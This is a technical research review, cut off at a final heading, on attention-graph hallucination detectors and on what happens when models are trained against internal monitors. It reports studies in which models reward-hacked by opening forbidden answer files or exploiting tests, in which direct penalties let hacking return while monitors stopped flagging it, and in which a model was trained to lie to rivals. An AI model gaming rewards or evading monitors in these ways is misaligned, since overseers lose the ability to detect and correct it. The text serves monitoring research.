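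In Llama-3.1-8B, d is 128. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so token 1,000 has at least 871 free directions, while tokens up to position 129 may have none. A short trivia question with a short answer may therefore have no exactly free directions, while a summary of a long article has many. Changing a row along a free direction generally changes how much attention particular tokens receive, and therefore the eigenvalues in LapEigvals.

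Brunner and colleagues also measured how much attention has no effect on the output. They split each attention map into a part that the value vectors cancel out and a part that reaches the output, called effective attention. In BERT, an early language model in which d is 64, raw and effective attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens. Between 64 and 128 tokens, the correlation between them fell as texts grew longer.

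In BERT's middle layers, raw attention has a large peak on the marker that separates sentences. The peak disappears in effective attention, so it had no influence on the output. The separator behaves much like an attention sink, but SinkProbe was found to rely on sinks with large value vectors. Both findings can be true because BERT has many sinks that don't affect the output, and the SinkProbe finding covers only the sinks its probe selects, in different models.

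*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) later tightened the definition by requiring that the head be able to produce the alternative weights through its own earlier computation. This requirement is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, and it excludes many alternatives. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a token's query vector has 128 numbers, so the head can't independently set the token's matching scores with a thousand other tokens.

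*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) nevertheless accepts that, for relatively long inputs, attention weights can change without changing the output. It proposes another way to remove the inactive part of attention. Unlike effective attention, which can contain negative numbers, the result is a valid set of weights that sum to 1. A detector that used either version would not respond to changes that the value vectors cancel out, but it could still respond to changes that reach the output without making the answer more accurate.

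That last kind of change probably matters more. The identifiability results require a head's output to stay exactly the same, but a model that evades a monitor only has to keep giving the same answers. Many different internal states lead to the same next word, so training has more room to change attention than the count of free directions suggests. None of these results shows that gradient descent would find a given change, or that it would do so instead of making the model more accurate.

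### Must a successful attack lower connectivity?

Binkowski and colleagues call sink scores only "a correlational signal" and do not claim that false answers necessarily produce an abnormal spectrum. If the link were necessary, training could not remove the signal without removing the errors.

Noël's 2026 paper *Spectral Guardrails* makes a stronger claim about prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model processes so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. The paper claims to prove that a successful injection must collapse the Fiedler value, because a working injection and a healthy attention graph are "mathematically incompatible". The abstract states no conditions for this claim.

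Such a proof needs two premises: that a model follows injected instructions only if it has nearly stopped attending to the original ones, and that this loss of attention always nearly splits the attention graph in two.

The second premise has some support. If the total edge weight between a group of a tokens and the remaining b tokens is c, the Fiedler value is at most

c (1/a + 1/b).

This follows from assigning the same number to every token in a group in the formula for λ₂. Suppose 100 injected tokens follow 100 tokens of original text, and each injected token places 2% of its attention on the original text. The symmetric edges between the two groups then have a total weight of 1, so λ₂ is at most 0.02. Noël uses the Cheeger inequality, a closely related result, to interpret low connectivity in the tool-use study.

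But the start-of-text marker belongs to the first group, and it usually receives a lot of attention. If the injected tokens place 60% of their attention on the marker and none on the original instructions, the bound rises to 0.6, which rules out almost nothing. The Fiedler value is exactly 0.5 when every token attends only to the marker, and also when every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. So the Fiedler value of the Laplacian L = D − W can't distinguish a head that attends to all of the instructions from one that attends to none of them.

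Averaging the heads makes a collapse even less likely. Adding edges to a graph never lowers any of its Laplacian eigenvalues. *The Devil is in the Spectrum* (2026) uses this fact to design a language model with fixed connections alongside attention, so that the combined graph stays connected even if the attention graph doesn't. Sinks can have the same effect in an ordinary model. If half the heads in a layer attend only to the start marker, the averaged graph has a Fiedler value of at least 0.25, whatever the other heads do.

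The first premise also fails as a general rule. Two models can differ only in their final output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a choice of word. Their attention maps for the prompt, and therefore the eigenvalues, are identical, but one model can start to obey the injected instruction while the other starts to refuse. No theorem about these maps alone can therefore establish which model will obey. A proof would have to assume that obedience requires a particular attention pattern, and whether real models satisfy that assumption is an empirical question.

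*Attention Tracker*, by Hung, Ko and colleagues, found that during a prompt injection attack, particular heads tend to move their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. This doesn't imply that a layer's whole attention graph splits into disconnected parts.

The detection results in *Spectral Guardrails* don't settle this question either. A probe that combines several spectral measures across layers reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99 on seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. On the benchmark with the fewest telltale words, it scored 0.965, compared with 0.951 for a method that only counts words. The probe might have detected that an injection was present rather than that it worked.

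Attention reveals whether a prompt contains an injection. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes on attention features to detect injections, and they reached an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. On Qwen3-8B, probes trained on only one of six attack types still scored 1.000 on all six. *BASIS* contrasts these probes with a test that detects an injection only when it succeeds. A spectral probe could therefore score well on prompts where the attack fails, and that result would not show what a successful attack must do.

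### Must a false answer leave a mark?

The argument about output layers also applies to factual errors. Two models could have the same attention map for the question "What is the capital of Australia?", yet one could begin its answer with "Canberra" and the other with "Sydney". Their maps would differ only once the answers did, partly because the words are different.

The theory behind the symmetric detectors doesn't mention truth at all. Noël (2025) proves that for hidden states X with an average of zero,

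‖X‖² ≤ E/λ₂,

where E is the Dirichlet energy. In map P, with hidden states 1, −1, 1 and −1, the energy is 0.8 and the Fiedler value is 0.2, so both sides equal 4. The inequality means that if strongly connected tokens have similar hidden states and the graph is well connected, all the hidden states must be similar. They could be similar in a true answer or a false one.

*Self-Attention as Transport* proves that attention spread evenly over earlier text has a conductance of at least 0.2 wherever the text is cut, while the conductance of attention limited to a few recent tokens falls far below that in long texts. The paper calls this "a structural fact about the matrices" and treats its relation to errors as a separate, empirical question.

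Its measurements also show that normal connectivity varies between models, so a level that looks like a breakdown in one can be ordinary in another. On HaluEval, 18% of GPT-2's heads fell below 0.2, compared with 51% in Pythia-160M and 80% in Flan-T5's decoder.

Connectivity can also collapse when nothing is wrong with the text. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) compared sentences in the active and passive voice. In the second layer of Phi-3, the average Fiedler value was 0.90 for active sentences and 0.14 for passive ones. Across ten data points per model, changes in connectivity correlated with performance at −0.976 in Phi-3, −0.627 in Qwen2.5-7B, and −0.143 in Llama-3.2-3B, where the confidence interval (−0.62 to 0.41) includes zero. The paper links these differences to how the models were trained. If ordinary training can produce a drop this large over a harmless change in grammar, the spectrum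 can change without a change in accuracy.

### Errors in models without attention

Another way to test the connection is to study models without attention. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text. They compared five pairs of similar size, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same data with the same tokenizer.

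Sadi and colleagues asked the largest pair of models 200 obscure factual questions. Each model answered 3 correctly, and both made factual errors on the same 182 questions. A model can evidently hallucinate without an attention graph. The test is weaker evidence of how much attention contributes, because both scores are close to zero, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't rule out a smaller role for attention.

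Attention made a clear difference when the error came from the prompt. The researchers planted a false statement among true ones, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then asked about it. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases, and its attention-free Mamba counterpart in 566. The gap was much wider in the 1.4-billion-parameter pair, where Pythia repeated it in 96.4% of the longer texts and Mamba in 29.4%. Pythia also repeated falsehoods about facts that both models had learned correctly. The prompts included worked examples that asked the models to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the planted statement was partly following instructions.

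Such errors may be particularly hard to detect from attention. Pythia copied planted true statements as readily as false ones. Copying "Canberra" is the same operation as copying "Sydney" from the same place in a text, so there is no obvious reason for their attention maps to differ in a way that reveals which statement is true.

Rearranging attention also can't correct errors of memory when the model lacks the fact it needs. In a second experiment, Sadi and colleagues took 111 wrong answers from three instruction-tuned models and asked the models separately about the first fact that each answer got wrong. The models answered correctly in only 2 cases, so they mostly lacked the facts.

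An attention-based detector may still detect such errors, because a model that lacks a fact may process the question differently from one that has it. But penalizing the detector's score doesn't teach the model the missing fact. Unless the training data also contains that fact, the model can lower the score only by declining to answer, writing something else, or changing its internal processing.

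### Intervening on sinks and heads

Binkowski and colleagues propose a more direct test in which researchers manipulate the sinks, for instance by switching off heads or penalizing large attention outputs, and check whether hallucinations become rarer without harm to other abilities. Such a test has to measure the heads' outputs as well as their sink scores. If the value vectors cancel the change, the answers will stay the same, and the test won't show whether active sinks cause errors.

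The closest research is on models that process images as well as text. *KVSmooth* (2026) describes several methods meant to reduce hallucinations by moving attention away from sinks. Among them, AttnReal redirects attention from sinks in the text to the image, and FarSight reserves part of the attention for later context. *KVSmooth*'s own method corrects the hidden states of sink tokens instead of redistributing attention.

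These methods target errors in which the model neglects an image that contains the answer. Shifting attention to the image can supply the missing evidence. A model answering trivia from memory has no such evidence in its prompt, so success with images would not show that the approach works for trivia.

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) tests two explanations for why vision-language models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether something is in a picture. One is that they pay too little attention to the image, in which case increasing that attention should reduce this tendency most. The other is that attention to system tokens, which carry general instructions, is redundant and crowds out the rest. In that case, moving attention from those tokens to either the image or the text should work best. The paper counts attention as redundant if removing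 it does no harm or improves performance. As its title indicates, it favours the second explanation.

Training a model to lower a detector's score might not reduce errors, even if errors fall when an experimenter chooses where attention goes. A penalty on the score rewards any change that lowers it, including changes that send attention from one uninformative token to another.

An experiment on detecting injected concepts, rather than on hallucination, shows that attention to the first token can change regardless of whether the model succeeds at the task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected the internal representation of a concept into a model's activations and tested whether the model detected it. The stronger the injection, the less attention the last prompt token paid to the first token, the start-of-text marker. The trend was similar for the 20 concepts the model detected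 most often and the 20 it detected least often, so the fall in attention did not indicate whether the model would detect the concept.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, questions how much switching off an attention head reveals about its role. Researchers often assign a role to a head if removing it damages a behaviour, its activity contains information about the task, and restoring it repairs the damage. As the title indicates, a head can meet all three criteria and still fail a stricter test of whether its contribution transfers. A head that appears responsible for hallucinations on one set of questions may therefore not have the same role on another.

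## What happens when models are trained on an internal monitor's score?

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model against a score computed from the Laplacian eigenvalues of its attention. Binkowski and colleagues used LapEigvals only to classify finished answers. However, researchers have trained models on the scores of monitors that read hidden states, and several tested both the model's behaviour and the monitor afterwards. Their experiments allow comparisons between direct penalties and rewards, and between monitors that read the model in training and monitors that read a frozen copy (an earlier version with fixed weights).

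### Two ways to lower the same score

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" 40% of the time and "Sydney" 60% of the time. A monitor gives "Canberra" a hallucination score of 0.2 and "Sydney" a score of 0.8, so the average score is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. A training step can lower this average in the two ways that distinguish reward shaping from a direct penalty. For small changes, the two contributions are

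change from the text = Σ s(y) Δπ(y)

change from the internal states = Σ π(y) Δs(y).

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y, s(y) is its score, and Δ marks the change made by the training step.

If the model learns to say "Canberra" half the time, the first sum is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.06. If the model answers as before but "Sydney" now scores 0.7, the second sum is 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.06. The average score falls to 0.50 in both cases, but the model makes fewer errors only in the first.

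Reward shaping works through the first sum. The model samples several answers, and training raises the probability of those with above-average rewards, so the answers must vary. If all 16 sampled answers are "Sydney" with the same score, none is above average, and the monitor's score has no effect on training. A direct penalty would still lower the score of "Sydney". This difference matters most when the model doesn't know a fact, because it then rarely samples the right answer.

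Reward shaping can still change the second sum by accident. If the monitor reads the internal states of a frozen copy of the model as it processes the answers, Δs(y) is zero for every answer, so hiding something inside the trained model earns no reward. With an attention-graph monitor, the eigenvalues would come from the copy's attention maps, so shifting attention in the trained model would not affect them.

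The model can still exploit errors in how the monitor scores text. If "Sydney, of course" happens to score 0.1, it earns a higher reward than "Canberra". Using a frozen copy doesn't correct such errors, and because the copy never changes, the model can exploit them throughout training.

### RLFR: rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad and colleagues tested frozen-copy scoring on hallucinations. They used their method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. The model wrote long answers to factual questions. One probe located the claims in each answer, and a second estimated whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model received it again in a separate context and either kept, retracted or corrected it.

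Two more probes then scored the retractions and corrections, using the hidden states of a frozen copy of the model. The reward was this score multiplied by the original model's scores for legibility and staying on topic. Training ran for 360 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, provided the labels for the probes and judged the results.

The researchers report a 58% reduction in hallucinations. For every 100 false claims by the original model, the reduction breaks down as follows:

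| Source of the reduction | False claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer reduce errors in the rest of it | 35 |
| The model fixes or retracts flagged claims | 13 |
| Remaining false claims | 42 |

Only the first row shows what the trained model does when it simply answers a question. Much of the remaining reduction doesn't require training, since the original model had a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and with its corrections placed in the answer. The 58% figure also depends on choosing the best of 32 proposed corrections, but it was only slightly lower without this step.

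RLFR based the reward on the model's corrections, not its original answers, so the 10% improvement on its own answers was a side effect. The probes that flagged claims were not part of the reward. RLFR therefore differs from penalizing a model whenever a detector gives its answer a high hallucination score.

Prasad and colleagues counted 63.4 claims per answer from the trained model and 63.6 from the original, so making fewer claims does not explain the 10% improvement. When corrections were placed in the text, the count fell to 59.1 claims per answer, which may account for a small part of the overall 58% improvement. The trained model's answer won 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons judged by Gemini. Across ten standard benchmarks, its scores fell by at most two percentage points.

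The researchers also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They sampled 32 corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to select the best, based on hidden states from either the original or the trained model. The selected corrections succeeded about equally often in both cases. This is good evidence that the probes still ranked corrections well, although it comes from only one training run. It doesn't test whether a fixed cutoff on the probes' scores would still work.

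When the trained model wrote answers with corrections in place, 85% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. These figures cover only the trained model, so they don't show whether training made the probes less sensitive.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe. They add that this could plausibly change with further optimization. Most of the improvement came by step 300, but the rate of successful corrections was still rising at step 360. All the trained models in their main comparison used rewards from the frozen copy, so the results can't show whether the copy was necessary.

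### The same score with and without gradients

Fel and colleagues compared these options in experiments on reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a shortcut its developers did not intend. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target and told the model not to open a separate file that contained the target itself. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also learn to find it without opening the file.

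With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then ran three versions in which they subtracted a monitor's score from the reward. In two, the monitor read the model in training, once with gradients passing through the score and once without. In the third, it read a frozen reference model. The paper's set-up description identifies this model as Qwen3.6-35B, which is larger than the model in training, but a later passage calls it the frozen base model.

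All three versions nearly eliminated the peeking within about ten updates, and the model's rate of honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. When the researchers replaced the monitor with a random direction in the hidden states, peeking rose to 100% as before. The improvement also carried over to a task the models had not seen in training, chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. The original model opened that file in 30% of puzzles, compared with at most 0.4% for the models trained with a monitor.

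Training made the original probe less accurate in all three versions, especially the one with gradients. The researchers ran a fixed set of texts through each trained model and applied the probe to the resulting hidden states. Its balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.98 before training. After 150 updates, it was 0.57 in the version with gradients and 0.87 to 0.90 in the other two. Newly fitted probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in all three versions.

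The version with gradients therefore both removed the behaviour and ruined the original monitor. This isn't evasion, because the behaviour fell along with the score. But a team that kept using that monitor would be unlikely to notice if the peeking returned.

Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained two models to stop giving harmful answers. In this experiment, the monitor's score was the whole reward. They compared an existing method, which sends gradients through a probe, with rewards based on a difference of means. This measure takes the average hidden state for harmful answers, subtracts the average for safe ones, and scores a new answer by how far its hidden states lie in that direction. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

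| | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Safe requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Probe with gradients | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward, model in training | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Reward, frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |

The rewards reduced harmfulness further and preserved the original probe better, but the models also refused many more harmless requests. The researchers had not used these requests to choose among versions of the model. Training on a hallucination monitor's score could similarly lead a model to stop answering questions it could have answered correctly.

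The table doesn't isolate the effect of gradients, because the methods also used different measures of harmfulness. Two further comparisons isolate it better. The first used the same probe either with gradients or only as a reward. The probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates with gradients, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 when it served only as a reward. A control run without a penalty on harm ended at 0.87. The second comparison added a penalty with gradients through the trained model's own hidden states to a training objective based on the frozen copy. This lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3-8B. Each setting had only one seed, but the effect appeared in both models.

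Longer training with gradients made the original probe misleading. After 400 updates on Mistral, its AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87, which means the model still encoded the information, but differently.

### Why the information survives

To explain why models keep such information, Fel and colleagues analysed a small linear network. They blocked the direction in which the network encoded an unwanted feature and let training continue. The network began to encode the feature in another direction, at a rate proportional to

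E[δx],

the average product of the network's error δ on an example and the feature's value x. If the feature would help the network reduce its errors, this average is not zero and training rebuilds the feature. If the feature has no such use, this process does not bring it back.

Blocking the new direction as well doesn't always solve the problem. In a small nonlinear network, the researchers repeatedly found the feature's current direction and blocked it. When they did this often, a linear probe could detect almost no trace of the feature, but a nonlinear probe could still recover it almost perfectly, and the network still used it. They ran this experiment with only one seed. In the harmfulness experiments on real language models, nonlinear probes did only slightly better than new linear ones, so there was little sign that those models encoded harmfulness in a form that only nonlinear probes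 could detect.

Sending gradients through the hidden states doesn't always ruin a monitor. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues penalized how strongly a model's preferences depended on a direction associated with sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), rather than how much of the concept was present. The penalty prevented the rise in sycophancy that the same training data otherwise caused, and the AUROC of the original direction fell only from 0.981 to 0.931. This kind of penalty suits hallucination less well, because a model's answers should depend on its uncertainty.

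### Direct penalties over 720 steps

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) made a longer comparison, also on reward hacking, in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems in an environment where some exploits make the tests pass without a correct solution. The instructions described the exploits and prohibited them. The original model almost never used them, but it used them frequently after ordinary reinforcement learning.

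Their main monitor, called RET after the researchers' Representational Effective Theory, is a small network that summarizes the hidden states up to each token and gives a hacking score from 0 to 1. They prepared it before the reinforcement learning by running hacking and honest solutions, written by another language model, through the original model. The monitor separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995 in a later version of the model that hacked.

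The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with a monitor in the objective, using two methods. With reward shaping, tokens that the monitor flagged got a lower reward, and a response with many high-scoring tokens lost its bonus for passing the tests. With a direct penalty, the rewards stayed the same, but the training loss included the scores of flagged tokens. They ran each method for 720 steps, twice the original length, with three seeds.

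Afterwards, they ran 278 known hacking responses and 275 honest ones through each trained model and applied its monitor with the original cutoffs:

| Method and monitor | Hacking during training | Known hacking responses flagged at step 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping, RET | Near zero in all three seeds | Nearly all |
| Reward shaping, linear probe | Near zero in all three seeds | Nearly all |
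| Direct penalty, RET | Low for about 300 steps, then returned in all three seeds | None |
| Direct penalty, RET with a linear output | Near zero in two seeds, returned in the third | None |
| Direct penalty, linear probe | Returned in all three seeds | None |
| Direct penalty, difference of means | Returned in all three seeds | None |

Reward shaping also raised the share of held-out problems that the model solved without hacking, compared with training without a monitor, but it did not work with every monitor. A run with the difference-of-means monitor ended early because the reward collapsed to zero, and that monitor also flagged ordinary text.

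In the runs where hacking returned, the monitor raised no alarm even on known examples of hacking. This is much closer to evasion than what Fel and colleagues found, since their models had stopped hacking. In the two successful runs with a linear output, the model hardly hacked, but the original alarm no longer worked either.

Although the alarm stayed silent, the monitor still separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993 after the direct penalty with the main version of RET. The cutoffs probably explain much of the alarm's silence. The penalty applied only to tokens that scored above 0.5, while the alarm required at least 20 tokens above 0.7. Hacking tokens that scored 0.4 would avoid both, even if they still ranked above all the others.

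Fel and colleagues did not see hacking return with gradients, but their main runs lasted only 150 updates. Their version also kept the reward term, which directly discourages the model from writing hacking responses, whereas Ustaomeroglu and Qu's direct penalty has only the term for internal states. The two studies also used different models, tasks and monitors, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

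### Whose hidden states did the monitor read?

In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's direct-penalty runs, the monitor read the hidden states of the model being trained, which is necessary for gradients to change the model through those states. In their description of reward shaping, the monitor is frozen and no gradients pass through it. This does not imply that it read a frozen copy of the language model, because the monitor's weights can stay fixed while the hidden states it reads keep changing.

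It's unclear from the account whether those hidden states came from the original model or the one in training. If they came from the model in training, the experiment shows that a reward without gradients can preserve a monitor for 720 steps even without a frozen copy. If they came from the original model, the result would be further evidence for frozen-copy scoring. The tests after training used the trained models' hidden states, so either way the monitor still recognized the known responses.

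Those tests used text from an earlier hacking model. They show that the monitor detects familiar kinds of hacking, but a model trained on a reward might also learn kinds that the monitor has never scored. Ustaomeroglu and Qu partly address this by separately checking the trained models' own answers with fixed rules instead of the monitor. These rules cover known exploits, so they could miss an unfamiliar one.

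### When the reward rises and the results don't improve

Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy, which left only the text to optimize. Extended training on the harmfulness reward turned answers into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which got low harmfulness scores but were useless to anyone with an ordinary request. The original probe still worked fairly well, so testing the monitor alone would not have revealed the problem.

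Running an attention-graph monitor on a frozen copy of the model would not stop the model in training from improving its reward by changing the length of its answers. Counting claims, as Prasad and colleagues did, would detect some of these changes but miss padding that contains no claims.

An internal score can also fail as a guide when nobody trains the model. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes an experiment with Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the model's internal activity into features. Some features tracked the phases of the task, and in a small pilot these features were associated with the task's outcome. At each step, the researchers sampled several action sequences and had the robot carry out the one whose features scored highest.

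The selected actions scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials. Without selection, Octo-Base succeeded in all four, and the researchers' sampling procedure succeeded in three. Choosing actions at random, or by randomly chosen features, also gave one success in four.

Four trials are far too few to estimate a success rate. Random selection did equally badly, so the internal score may have been irrelevant rather than harmful, since a feature can be associated with success without being useful for choosing what to do. Training cannot have corrupted the features, because the model's weights never changed.

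### Training on attention itself

Several recent methods train models on their attention, mostly to make them use an image or video properly. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026) adds a loss term that compares the model's current attention with its attention when it wrote a sampled answer. Training keeps the attention close to that earlier pattern if the answer earned an above-average reward, and pushes it away if the answer did worse.

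*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) explains the appeal of this approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning, including reward shaping, affects attention only through the probabilities of the words the model writes. A loss term that contains the attention weights, such as a penalty, acts on them directly. The eigenvalues in LapEigvals are simple combinations of attention weights, so gradients from a penalty on its score could also reach those weights directly.

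Other methods use attention as a reward. *GraphThinker* (2026) rewards a model for the share of attention that its response places on a video, but only if the response meets a minimum standard of quality. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) first identifies the words in a response whose predictions change when it masks the image. It then rewards the model for attending more to the image at those words than elsewhere, but only if the final answer is correct. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) describes a reward model that scores attention and hidden states together.

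The conditions in *GraphThinker* and *Faithful-MR1* stop the model from earning the attention reward with a bad answer. A similar condition would protect a hallucination penalty, but it would require the fact-checking that the detector was meant to replace.

These methods show that training can change attention, but their purpose is to improve a model's answers rather than detect errors. The red-teaming report *CORVUS* (2026) found that fine-tuning can degrade hallucination detectors that examine an answer in a single pass, including an attention-based one.

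Newly fitted probes could still detect harmfulness and rule-breaking in the hidden states, perhaps because the models still needed that information. The same may not hold for attention spectra. A model has no obvious need for particular eigenvalues, and training has room to change them because attention can vary somewhat without changing the output. If false answers have unusual spectra only as a by-product of how the model computes them, penalizing that difference directly could remove it entirely. A new probe on the same eigenvalues would then fail to detect false answers, even if the model made as many errors as before.

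## Can a detector fail although nobody trained against it?

A detector can lose accuracy through drift even if its score is not used in training. Suppose a team fits a hallucination probe and then fine-tunes the model on medical questions. Fine-tuning will change the hidden states and attention weights that the probe takes as input, but the probe's coefficients will stay the same.

A probe with two inputs scores each answer as w·x + b, where x holds the two internal quantities and w and b are fixed. If fine-tuning adds the same shift δ to x for every answer, every score changes by w·δ, and the old cutoff can misclassify answers. The ranking stays the same, so a new cutoff is enough to correct the problem. Noël proposes choosing a cutoff for each new model using a small set of examples.

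Fine-tuning can also change the direction that separates true from false answers. Suppose w is (1, 0) and false answers exceed true ones by (2, 0) on average, so their average scores differ by 2. If fine-tuning rotates this difference by an angle θ, the gap in scores becomes 2 cos θ, which is 1 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90. Beyond 90 degrees, false answers score lower than true ones on average. The two groups remain as far apart as before, so a new probe could still separate them.

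### Monitors after routine model updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often such losses occur. Duan fitted linear probes to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of a prompt. Three of the probes detected harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, the last of these in synthetic prompts. A fourth, the "refusal-compliance" probe, separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and applied the old probes to the new hidden states, which gave 2,520 comparisons across layers and random seeds.

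Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to the original weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
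| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. A small drop in AUROC can also come with a larger drop in how many cases a probe catches. For the high-stakes probe, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

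The personal-information probe lost at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons, the harmfulness probe in 36%, the high-stakes probe in 21% and the refusal-compliance probe in 8%. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have disturbed the features that the personal-information probe used. But fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal-compliance probe almost intact, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always degrade the probe that monitors it.

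Duan could partly predict the losses from facts available before testing the updated model. These included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the hidden states of the two classes were. For a family of updates left out when fitting the predictor, predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of group averages. For a model left out, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, a small advantage from a test with only two models. Most of the predictive power came from basic facts such as the monitor, layer and update.

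In 42 cases where Duan fitted a new probe, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also restored detection without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applying the original probe to the result. In a separate test, all 111 cases that needed repair either regained half the lost AUROC or exceeded 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the personal-information probe returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts failed. The information had therefore mostly survived in a different form.

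Fine-tuning can also make errors easier to detect. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*. The models' accuracy rose by at most about 6 percentage points, but the AUROC of some detectors rose by up to 0.14. These detectors compare several sampled answers or use the probability of an answer, and they tended to do better when answers varied less in length. Results were mixed for detectors based on token entropy and for new probes on hidden states. A change in a detector's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model has become more accurate.

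### A truth probe that ranked almost every case backwards

When a probe fails completely, the information it was meant to read may still be intact in the model. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this with a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite answer to a rival. After reinforcement learning on this game, Gemma-2-9B lied in every rival trial evaluated.

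Jayabahu fitted a probe to read the true bit from the model's hidden state just before it answered. A probe fitted only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, using the same hidden states, scored 1.000 in all three runs.

The labels explain how both results are possible:

| Trial | True bit | Answer the game requires |
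|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials the two columns are identical, so those trials can't be used to tell whether a probe reads the truth or the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the columns are opposites, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer add up to 1. The probe that scored 0.006 for the truth therefore scored 0.994 for the required answer. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

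A second experiment produced a similar contrast without any training. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted a new probe on each version's ally trials, and these probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across the 14 versions. For one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both had classified held-out ally trials perfectly. The model's weights never changed, so this gap came from how Jayabahu fitted the probes.

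The experiments have limits. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which a team may not have. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. In a version where the model had to infer the bit, probes fitted on both kinds of trial could reach 1.000 in later layers, but no model lied reliably. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which deception probes averaged 0.376 on unfamiliar topics after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probes. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused those failures.

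Hallucination datasets can have the same ambiguity. According to *Self-Attention as Transport*, hallucinations make up a few percent of the shortest quarter of HaluEval's answers but about 99% of the longest quarter. A probe fitted on such data may mostly measure length. If fine-tuning made all answers longer, the probe would flag more of them even if the model didn't hallucinate more often.

### How training changes attention heads

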